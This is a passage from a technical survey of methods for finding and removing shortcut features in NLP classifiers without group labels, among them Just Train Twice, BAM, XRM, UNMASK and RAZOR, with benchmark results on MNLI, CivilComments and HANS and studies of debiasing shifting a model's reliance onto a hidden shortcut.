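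The effect on the shortcut depends on each group's share of the error set. Contradictions with a negation word appear there at only 0.19 times their usual frequency, because the identification model gets most of them right. By Idrissi and colleagues' count, contradictions make up 76% of the examples with a negation word in the original training data. After the repetition, they make up about 53% of those examples, compared with about 37% of all examples. Just Train Twice therefore weakens the negation shortcut considerably but does not remove it, even though almost 98% of the examples it repeats are not contradictions with a negation word.

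On CivilComments, the error set seems to have little to do with the shortcut. Toxic comments appear in it about 8.5 times as often as in the training data, whichever demographic group they mention, and non-toxic comments that mention one hardly appear at all. The error set contains about 11% of the training data, the same as the share of comments that are toxic. The identification model must have labeled almost every comment non-toxic, so its error set is nearly identical to the set of toxic comments. Repeating them six times roughly balances the two labels, which explains why class balancing does as well in the retest.

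Liu and colleagues also replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group on Waterbirds, the image dataset in which the background is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, falling from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the particular images hardly matter as long as the mixture of groups stays the same.

On Waterbirds, repeating the whole error set works better than repeating only the counterexamples. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and the error set includes many waterbirds on water, even though the shortcut works for them. Removing these images lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to repeat only birds on the wrong background, accuracy was 75.9%, far below the score with the error set. Replacing images at random while preserving only whether the bird matched its background also reduced accuracy, since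 this changes the balance of labels. Part of the benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes from correcting the label imbalance, as on CivilComments. MNLI has balanced labels, so the method has no such imbalance to correct there.

Keeping the error set fixed also matters. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried replacing it during training with the final model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they did this every 50 epochs but 77.1% when they did it every 10. A related method, CVaR DRO, updates its focus at every step, concentrating on the examples with the highest current loss. It scored 68.0% on MNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments, little better than ordinary training. As the final model learns the counterexamples, they drop out of the set of current mistakes, so training no longer emphasizes them.

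### Why the settings depend on group labels

Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels in training, but for the scores above, Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Ordinary training scored 72.6% when tuned with group labels.

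Average accuracy is a poor guide for tuning the identification model because the shortcut raises it. Choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, which let the model fit the counterexamples and make the error set less informative. On Waterbirds, the method works well when the identification model trains for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range, but average accuracy does not reveal this range.

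Just Train Twice also does poorly on text without group labels. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that its worst-group accuracy without any group labels was 65.1% on MNLI and 51.0% on CivilComments, compared with 67.9% and 67.2% for ordinary training. Removing group labels from validation hurts other methods too. Idrissi and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 19.7 points for Just Train Twice, 15.6 for ordinary training and 13.1 for class balancing across two text and two image datasets.

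Choosing settings with validation examples labeled by group reintroduces knowledge of the shortcut, because someone must name the shortcut before anyone can label the examples. Each combination of settings produces a different error set and final model, and researchers use the labels to pick the combination that works best against that particular shortcut. If the data contained another shortcut that nobody had named, this choice would not account for it.

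Knowing what to label matters much more than the number of labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. If a developer can already describe the shortcut, this method can reduce it with little labeling, but it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown shortcut.

A developer with such labels can also use them more directly. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, first train a network in the ordinary way on data without group labels. They then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer with group DRO on separate, labelled data. They use separate data because a large network can memorise the counterexamples it trains on, and its output on those is then a poor guide to its output on new ones. The approach assumes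 the network has already learned the features it needs and only weighs them badly.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for DFR, a similar method that also retrains the last layer. DFR's worst-group accuracy is 74.7% on MNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, slightly better than the original results for Just Train Twice. When group labels are available, guessing the groups from a first model's mistakes has no obvious advantage.

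### Class accuracy as a substitute

One way to choose settings without group labels is to compare validation accuracy across classes. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) does this in BAM, a successor to Just Train Twice. BAM stops training when the average gap in validation accuracy between pairs of classes is smallest.

BAM also changes how the first model trains. Each training example $i$ gets its own adjustable vector $b_i$, which is added to the network's output $f(x_i)$ before the loss is computed:

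$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

Here, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If an example is hard, training can reduce its loss by changing $b_i$ without changing the network. The network has less time to rely on $b_i$ when an example is easy. Li, Liu and Hu then remove the vectors, collect the examples the network gets wrong, and continue training the same network with those examples repeated. Continuing worked better than starting again with a new model, which fits the results for forgettable examples.

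Without any group labels, BAM reaches a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% on MNLI and 79.3% on CivilComments. Its stopping rule suits CivilComments particularly well. In *Just Train Twice*, ordinary training reaches 57% to 75% accuracy on the groups of toxic comments and 75% to 96% on the non-toxic groups, so closing the gap between the two labels directly raises accuracy on the worst groups.

On MNLI, the link is much weaker. Li, Liu and Hu prove that if all groups have similar accuracies, the labels must too, but the reverse does not hold. Only 2.9% of neutral examples contain a negation word, so if a model's accuracy on those fell from 68% to zero, its accuracy on the neutral label would fall by about two points. The rule can still work if the accuracy gaps between labels and between groups happen to shrink together during training, as Li, Liu and Hu observed on their datasets.

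### Cross-risk minimisation

Pezeshki and colleagues object that tuning with group labels defeats the purpose of discovering groups. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), produces its own group labels for both the training and validation data.

XRM trains two networks with the same architecture, each on a random half of the training data. For every example, there is then one network that has not trained on it, and a mistake by that network can't be hidden by memorisation. Suppose this network predicts label $\hat y$ with probability $p_{\hat y}$, and the task has $n$ labels. XRM replaces the example's current label with $\hat y$ with probability

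$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(p_{\hat y} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With three labels, a wrong prediction made with 0.96 confidence replaces the label with probability 0.94, while one made with 0.40 confidence does so with probability 0.10. A prediction that matches the current label changes nothing. The other network then trains on the new label, so each network learns the other's confident mistakes and both rely more on the shortcut. A useful classifier should do the opposite, but this reliance makes the networks better at detecting counterexamples.

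Pezeshki and colleagues choose settings without group labels by picking those that leave the most labels changed at the end of training. They then mark every example that at least one of the two networks gets wrong. They combine this mark with the original label to form groups, and use group DRO to train and tune the final model on those groups.

On MNLI, worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training and 73.4% for group DRO with human group labels. On CivilComments, the three figures were 72.2%, 67.2% and 73.8%. These results, averaged over ten runs, are good evidence that a model can recover much of the benefit of group labels on text. However, the gain on MNLI came with a large drop in average accuracy, from 82.1% to 75.8%.

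The inferred groups are also less reliable than human-labelled ones. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest instead of using group DRO, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 44.6% with inferred groups and 71.1% with human-labelled ones. Settings are chosen on the assumption that confident mistakes on unseen examples come from a shortcut. In a digit task where colour was the intended feature and shape was the misleading one, XRM lowered accuracy from 75% to 40%.

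### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods refine how the first model separates biased examples from counterexamples. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues average an ordinarily trained model's representations of the examples with each label. They treat an example as a counterexample if its representation is closer to another label's average than to its own label's average. The method therefore still collects mistakes, but from a classifier that picks the label with the nearest average.

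They then estimate what each label's average would be if the shortcut were uninformative, by giving the biased examples and the counterexamples equal weight. A simple rescaling of the representation moves examples towards these corrected averages, and a new final layer trains on the result. For a simplified task with two labels, they prove that the separation works if

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

where $\rho$ is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right and $B$ is its strength in the representation relative to the intended feature. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, it must be about 12% stronger than the intended feature. A weaker shortcut may go undetected, a limitation that they acknowledge.

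The method raised worst-group accuracy on both text datasets, from 68.1% to 73.1% on MNLI and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by about two points on MNLI and five on CivilComments.

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, also train the first model on little data, using a random 10% of the training set. For each label, they keep the half of the examples on which this model is most confident, then train a new model on those. This removes most counterexamples, so the new model relies more on the shortcut. After repeating the step, they group the examples by true label and predicted label, which gives nine groups for a task with three labels, instead of just right and wrong.

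Their weights favour rare groups more strongly than ordinary balancing does. The largest weight on an example can be 1,000 times the smallest, compared with 100 times if every group counts equally. They choose the final model by its accuracy on the worst label. CivilComments is the only text dataset in their main results, and their worst-group accuracy on it is 78.5%. It is a favourable test for this selection rule because its worst groups share a label. However, Zhao and Zhang warn that the first model's mistakes are a weaker signal of the shortcut on CivilComments, where the large groups mostly have one label and the small groups the other.

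The next table collects the results that use no group labels for training or tuning. Scores are average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Training | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 / 67.9 | 81.3 / 67.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.4 / 65.1 | 79.0 / 51.0 |
| BAM | 80.3 / 70.8 | 88.3 / 79.3 |
| XRM with group DRO | 75.8 / 72.1 | 84.0 / 72.2 |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 80.4 / 73.1 | 87.2 / 79.5 |
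| Zhao and Zhang | not tested | 87.0 / 78.5 |

The MNLI gains of three to five points are modest but fairly consistent. The CivilComments scores are harder to compare because the scores from ordinary training alone range from 57% to 67% across these papers. Just Train Twice may not achieve all the improvement its error sets allow. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024), a further correction to models already debiased with Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points on MNLI and 14.8 on CivilComments.

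*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) presents a method that matches strong competitors on most of its image benchmarks without group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for model selection with group labels estimated by an algorithm. On one image dataset, validation scores based on the estimated labels had no meaningful relation to test scores, so choosing a model by them was about as good as choosing at random. The algorithm may have found a different shortcut from the one in the test, and a developer without true group labels would have had no way to notice.

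## Naming the shortcut before removing it

A developer could catch that kind of mistake if the algorithm produced a readable description of the shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a large language model to write candidate shortcuts as short pieces of code. It then tests whether a trained classifier relies on each one, and debiases the classifier against those it does rely on, as if a researcher had described them in advance.

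### Searching for true-or-false expressions

The search on MNLI starts with 5,000 training pairs. GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It must write each pattern as a Python expression that is true or false for any sentence pair. One expression is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negations, such as "never" or "didn't". Another is true if the two sentences share more than two distinct words.

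This produced 625 candidates, which Ravuru and Srivastava narrowed down in four steps:

1. They merge duplicates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each expression against the examples that inspired it, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty ones. This left 172 expressions.
2. On 70% of the sample, they test whether each expression predicts a label, with a correction for the large number of tests.
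3. They repeat the test on the other 30% and keep only the expressions that pass again.
4. They rank the survivors by strength, coverage and precision, and keep ten.

Strength here is the odds ratio. If $b$ is the value of the expression and $k$ is a label, it is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y=k \mid b=1)\,/\,P(y\neq k \mid b=1)}{P(y=k \mid b=0)\,/\,P(y\neq k \mid b=0)}$$

An expression needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Coverage is the share of a label's examples for which the expression is true, and precision is the share of true cases that have the label. The ranking weights odds ratio, coverage and precision equally, so a rare pattern can rank first. The first-ranked expression is true when the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Its coverage of 1.0% and precision of 83% imply that it was true for about six of the 1,500 held-out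 pairs.

### Testing whether the classifier relies on a pattern

A classifier does not necessarily use a pattern that predicts a label in the data. The first check is whether the classifier predicts that label too often on counterexamples to the pattern. All ten expressions passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, so the outcome depended on the second check.

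For the second check, GPT-4o edits a pair so that the expression becomes false but the correct label stays the same. A program confirms that the expression is now false, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $k$ between the original $x$ and the edited version $x'$:

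$$\Delta p = p(k \mid x') - p(k \mid x)$$

A classifier that relies on the meaning should hardly change its answer. If the probability falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant, they conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern.

The program can miss a pattern when its expression doesn't list every form of a word. One original hypothesis denies that Nepalese temples may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The program counts the negation as removed because the negation expression lists "can't" but not "cannot". Edits like this would make the measured effect of negation too small. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern.

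The table lists the ten expressions. Changes are in percentage points for BERT, averaged over three training runs.

| Expression is true if | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
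| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| Exactly one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | Contradiction | 5.6 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
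| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava use it to argue that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong correlation. Their evidence is thin because the test had only 27 edited pairs and, by their own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting the effect. BERT's probability also fell nearly as much as it did for the ordinary negation expression. The individual changes overstate what each pattern contributes, because GPT-4o removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same pair.

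They describe the result as an independent rediscovery of the overlap and negation shortcuts. But the instructions to GPT-4o include "set intersection for word overlap" and length ratios as examples of what an expression may compute, and GPT-4o was probably trained on published work about MNLI's shortcuts. The search can clearly turn a suspected shortcut into working code, but MNLI is a poor test of whether it can find one that nobody has suspected.

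### When the pattern is part of the task

Film reviews test whether the method mistakes legitimate evidence for a shortcut, since words such as "terrible" and "brilliant" do indicate a reviewer's opinion. On two review datasets, the search returned lists of such words, with average odds ratios of about five. Editing them out changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, so none counted as a shortcut. Other words in the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion, and BERT still recognised it.

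On CivilComments, the same procedure verified all ten expressions for both models. Six contain words for demographic groups, and together they cover six of the eight groups in the dataset's annotations, missing only "male" and "female", although the search did not use those annotations. The largest effect, a fall of 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier should use them. The automatic check accepted them anyway, but a person reading the list could remove them.

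More training data would not remove the need to judge which features are shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that two causal models can produce the same training distribution and still differ in which feature will remain reliable outside it. Choosing between them requires something beyond the data, such as a person's judgement of a written description of the suspected shortcut.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses. In its safety subset, when a request for personal information is followed by a refusal phrase, the response is almost always the preferred one, with an odds ratio of 161. They list this among the spurious features, although refusing such a request may be what the subset is meant to reward. They had no model to test here, so the finding is only about the data.

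### Debiasing with the verified expressions

Each verified expression divides MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of the expression's two values and the three labels. Ravuru and Srivastava draw equal numbers of examples from these groups and pool the samples across expressions. They use the pooled sample in place of human group labels, either to retrain the last layer with DFR or to fine-tune the whole model. For product of experts, they train a shallow biased model whose only inputs are the expressions' values. The table gives accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, averaged over three runs.

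| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last layer only | no gain | no gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole model on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts, rare groups weighted up | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2 | 72.5 | not run | not run |

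The gain of 12.6 points on HANS is large, but plain BERT starts unusually low. The final accuracy of 65.0% is below the 68% to 72% that several proxy-model methods reach from a baseline of about 62%. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run product of experts with a proxy model in their own set-up, so their results can't show whether the description itself helps. Weighted product of experts did better than Just Train Twice on neutral MNLI pairs with a negation, raising BERT's accuracy from 62.1% to 73.2%, compared with 62.5% for Just Train Twice, though that group has only 87 test examples.

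Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a cruder search, replacing the expressions with ten single words chosen for their statistical association with the labels. With this list, product of experts scored 60.5% on HANS in a single run, a gain of about eight points, compared with 11 for the verified expressions. A list of single words can't express overlap between two sentences, so much of the improvement on HANS may have little to do with having named the overlap shortcut.

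On CivilComments, retraining the last layer with UNMASK's groups gave 71.8%, close to the published 70.1% for DFR with human labels. Using the ten single words, all of them insults, gave 64.8%. With product of experts, the insults did better, scoring 69.3% against 66.0% for the expressions. BAM and *Let Samples Speak* reach about 79% on this dataset without describing the shortcut, but their average accuracy is 87% to 88%, compared with 91% for UNMASK.

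### Flagging words without stating a rule

Other methods point to suspect words or texts but never state a rule. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, change the training text itself. They summarise each text $d$ as a vector $g(d)$, which combines how distinctive its words are with where they occur. The text's shortcut score is one minus its average similarity to the set $D'$ of texts with a different label:

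$$\gamma(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{d' \in D'} \cos\big(g(d),\, g(d')\big)$$

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the highest-scoring texts, and a second call to it checks that the label still holds. The method keeps the lowest-scoring version that passes, and repeats the process until texts with different labels look as similar as possible on the surface.

In a sample of 500 FEVER claims, rewriting reduced occurrences of "no" and "not" by 36%, although the method was given no information about negation. BERT's accuracy on an adversarial FEVER test set rose from 64.1% to 66.7%, with a standard deviation of two points. Its accuracy on MNLI rose from 70.2% to 74.1% after training on rewritten SNLI data. The evaluation did not include HANS. The score would have difficulty detecting word overlap, which depends on how two sentences relate and not on which words are common under a label. It also treats every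 surface difference between labels as a possible shortcut, including differences that belong to the task.

Besides using a very limited proxy model, DBR (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) works on individual words. It uses Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each input word contributed to a prediction, to pick three words in each text. It then masks these words and adds a penalty to the loss if the model's predictions for the masked and original texts diverge, which pushes the model to reach the same answer without them. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a flagged word may be a genuine cue, such as "excellent" in a review.

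That risk is general. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that penalties against shortcuts can also suppress the features that truly determine the label.

*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents Shortcut Guardrail, a method for developers who have a trained classifier but not its training data. It uses gradients to find the words that most influence the biased classifier's predictions, then trains a small LoRA module so that the classifier's representation of a text stays similar when a single word is masked. They report better overall and worst-group accuracy on shifted data for sentiment, toxicity and language inference, with no loss on in-distribution data. The method needs no description of the shortcut, but it looks only for shortcuts in individual words. Useful words can also have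 high gradients, so a high gradient doesn't show that a word is a shortcut.

### What the user learns about the shortcut

UNMASK gives the user a list of rules to inspect, and the user can repeat the editing test after debiasing. On BERT, retraining the last layer reduced the average effect of the edits by 62%, but it did not improve accuracy on HANS and lowered it by 3.4 points on MNLI. Product of experts reduced the effect less, by 52% with wide variation between runs, but raised HANS accuracy by 11 points, so a user who had only the editing test would have chosen the wrong method.

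RAZOR lets the user compare original and rewritten texts, and the attribution methods highlight words, but someone still has to work out what the changes or highlights have in common. A proxy model provides only predictions, so the user has to inspect its confident errors by hand to find out which patterns it has learned, as Sanh and colleagues did with TinyBERT. Legitimate evidence can therefore disappear from training without anyone noticing.

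UNMASK finds only shortcuts that GPT-4o proposes and a short expression can capture, whereas a proxy model can respond to any pattern it can learn. Shortcuts such as topic or style are too abstract to capture this way. Even on MNLI, none of the ten expressions checks whether the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise. Weighted product of experts scored 19.3% on HANS non-entailments of that type and 55.5% on those that only reuse the premise's words. Just Train Twice, which does not describe shortcuts, scored 25.5% on the copied stretches, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

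An empty list is also hard to interpret. In the RewardBench2 subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. As Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, the subset may contain no surface shortcut, or it may contain one that their expressions can't describe.

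## When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A shortcut that a debiasing method misses can influence the model more after debiasing than before. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by planting two shortcuts in the same data, debiasing against one and measuring how the other's influence changed.

### Six tasks with two planted shortcuts

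In each of the six tasks, a model makes a yes-or-no decision about two inputs. Three tasks use pairs of number sequences. The model must decide which sequence starts with the greater number, which has the greater sum of its first five numbers, or whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use English sentences and require the model to tell synonyms from antonyms, evaluate statements with "and" and "or", or decide whom a pronoun refers to.

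Every task has a real task feature that determines the label, a targeted shortcut (a token) and a hidden shortcut (overlap between the inputs). In the lexical inference task, which tests synonyms, the premise might be "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the hypothesis the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". This is an entailment because the two words are synonyms. Ravichander and colleagues planted the targeted shortcut by replacing "hate" with "like" in some entailments and with "love" in some non-entailments. They planted the hidden shortcut by adding "What we think" or "What we believe" to the front of both sentences, using the same phrase twice for entailments and different phrases for non-entailments.

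Both shortcuts predict the label in training. To measure reliance, the researchers need data in which the shortcuts are independent of each other and of the task feature. Let $v$ be the targeted shortcut, $o$ the hidden one and $t$ the task feature. Reliance on the targeted shortcut is the probability that the model's prediction $\hat y$ is the label that $v$ points to:

$$P(\hat y \mid v) = \sum_{t}\sum_{o} P(\hat y \mid v, o, t)\,P(o)\,P(t)$$

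A value of 0.5 means the shortcut has no influence, and 1 means the predictions always follow it. Swapping $v$ and $o$ in the formula gives reliance on the hidden shortcut.

### The switch to the hidden shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues debiased BERT with a supplied biased model that relies only on the targeted token. When the token is absent, this model gives both labels a probability of 0.5. Each cell in the table gives reliance on the targeted shortcut and then on the hidden one, averaged over five runs. The last column instead gives accuracy on clean data, which contain neither shortcut, for ordinary training and then for reweighting.

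| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 94.5 / 94.0 |
| Greater sum | 0.98 / 0.61 | 0.50 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 83.0 / 80.1 |
| Divisibility | 0.98 / 0.69 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.76 | 49.9 / 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.83 | 67.6 / 67.1 |
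| Logical inference | 0.85 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 100.0 / 99.7 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 50.2 / 51.1 |

Reweighting and product of experts remove nearly all the influence of the targeted shortcut, but both increase reliance on the hidden one in all six tasks. In lexical inference, reweighting cuts reliance on the token from 0.90 to 0.49 but raises reliance on overlap from 0.75 to nearly 1.00. BERT's predictions then follow the added phrases almost every time, even when the two words are antonyms. In commonsense inference, the pronoun task, reliance on the hidden shortcut reaches 1.00, while accuracy on clean data stays near the 50% expected from guessing.

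The usual tests would miss this. A challenge set for the token would show complete success, and clean accuracy in lexical inference changes by only half a point. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with challenge sets. A good score is evidence that a method found the targeted shortcut, but the set may contain other shortcuts, and a model can lose points for correctly ignoring them.

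The switch is most complete in the three tasks where BERT performs worst on clean data. But being able to do the task gives only partial protection. In logical inference, BERT gets nearly every clean item right, yet reweighting still raises its reliance on the hidden shortcut from 0.64 to 0.90. Ravichander and colleagues found largely the same behaviour when they repeated the three English tasks with DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model.

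### Why reliance on the other shortcut rises

Suppose the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 when an example contains the token. Reweighting then gives that example a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an example without the token. BERT therefore learns mostly from examples without the token, where overlap is the only shortcut left and predicts the label as well as before.

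Some of the increase could occur even if BERT learned nothing more about overlap. When two shortcuts point to different labels, a prediction can follow only one of them, so removing one lets the other determine more predictions.

*Peel, Don't Whack* analyzes this effect in a simplified linear model, where each feature adds a fixed amount to the score if it points to the right label and subtracts it otherwise. Suppose the intended feature has a strength of 2, the token 3 and overlap 4. If only overlap points to the wrong label, the score is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. Removing the token lowers the score to 2 − 4 = −2, and the model is wrong, although the strength of overlap hasn't changed. If both shortcuts point to the wrong label, removing the token improves the score from −5 to −2.

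The paper proves that, in this model, removing more shortcuts during training never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. An experiment with bird photographs shows the same pattern. The background and a watermark both predicted the type of bird. Randomising the background during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, a loss that worst-group accuracy alone would not show.

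The effects of shortcuts that favor the same answer may also add up in newer language models. Sun and colleagues built inference examples with several cues that all point to entailment. GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% with three cues per example and 55.8% with five. When it could reason before answering, it scored 87.9% and 57.1%. The five-cue set probably exaggerates the effect. A third of its examples count as neutral only because the hypothesis uses "he" for a person with a name like Alex, whom the premise never identifies as a man.

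### How the three losses differ

Ravichander and colleagues describe the rise in reliance on the hidden shortcut as consistent, but confidence regularisation lowers that reliance in three of the six tasks: from 0.73 to 0.65 in commonsense inference, from 0.61 to 0.56 in the greater-sum task, and by a negligible 0.01 in logical inference. It raises reliance in the other three, though by less than reweighting or product of experts does.

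One likely reason is that confidence regularisation still trains on the biased examples, so the main model depends less on the examples where overlap is the only shortcut. It also debiases less thoroughly, leaving reliance on the targeted token at 0.68 in commonsense inference, compared with less than 0.5 for the other two losses. Clean accuracy also falls, from 94.5% to 85.5% on the greater-number task and from 83.0% to 76.8% on the greater-sum task.

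Product of experts causes a much smaller switch to another shortcut than reweighting does on the greater-sum and logical tasks, but the two methods are equally bad on the three hardest tasks.

Label errors make the choice harder. As Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels to the lexical inference data, models trained ordinarily or with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted token, while models trained with the other methods relied more on overlap.

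A model may still represent a shortcut internally even when its reliance on that shortcut drops to 0.5, as Mendelson and Belinkov found for overlap and negation.

### Debiasing does not teach the task

Ravichander and colleagues also made versions of the six datasets in which the targeted token was the only planted shortcut, so BERT had no other planted shortcut to switch to. Debiasing again brought reliance on the token close to 0.5 in most cases. If shortcuts were the only thing keeping BERT from learning the task, clean accuracy should then have risen.

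Accuracy rose clearly only in the greater-number task, from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting. In commonsense inference, it was 50.3% with ordinary training and between 50.0% and 52.8% with the three debiasing losses. Accuracy on the divisibility task also stayed at 50%. In the remaining three tasks, every debiasing loss lowered accuracy, in the worst case from 85.3% to 69.8%.

Debiasing can help when a model is able to learn the task but learns the shortcut more easily. Down-weighting examples doesn't supply the knowledge needed to resolve a pronoun. This failure may be specific to the set-up, since BERT had only 2,080 training examples for commonsense inference. A stronger model, or one trained on more data, might succeed.

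### Whether weak proxy models repeat the failure

These experiments don't directly test methods for unknown shortcuts, because the supplied biased model captures exactly one shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that their targeted shortcut can also stand for everything a shallow model picks up, but it is an open question which shortcuts a proxy model picks up. It may capture several, as Utama and colleagues' proxy did with overlap and hypothesis cues, and debiasing could then weaken them together. If it misses one, the main model could switch to it.

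The closest existing test uses images. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car each match the label in 95% of training images. Among cars of the same type, whether the background matches is independent of whether the object does. After one epoch of ordinary training, the model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

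A proxy model's training time therefore affects which shortcut it detects. In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) had already argued that an undertrained model misses shortcuts that the main model learns later. Their method, DebiAN, repeats the search throughout training. A second network splits each label's examples into two groups to make the main model's average confidence differ as much as possible between them. The main model then gives more weight to the group on which it does worse.

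The table shows how many points each method's accuracy on UrbanCars falls below its in-distribution accuracy when one or both shortcuts are misleading.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, one-epoch proxy | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two-epoch proxy | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
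| DebiAN | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With a one-epoch proxy, Just Train Twice weakens the background shortcut and slightly strengthens the object shortcut. With a two-epoch proxy, it does the reverse. Either version still does better than ordinary training when both shortcuts mislead, as the linear model would predict. DebiAN avoids this trade-off but barely improves on ordinary training. Methods that use human labels, such as Group DRO, have the same problem if the labels cover only one shortcut.

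After two epochs, the proxy model's predictions matched the background and the object about equally often, yet debiasing helped with only the object. Training a proxy model to the point where it has learned both shortcuts may therefore not be enough to remove both.

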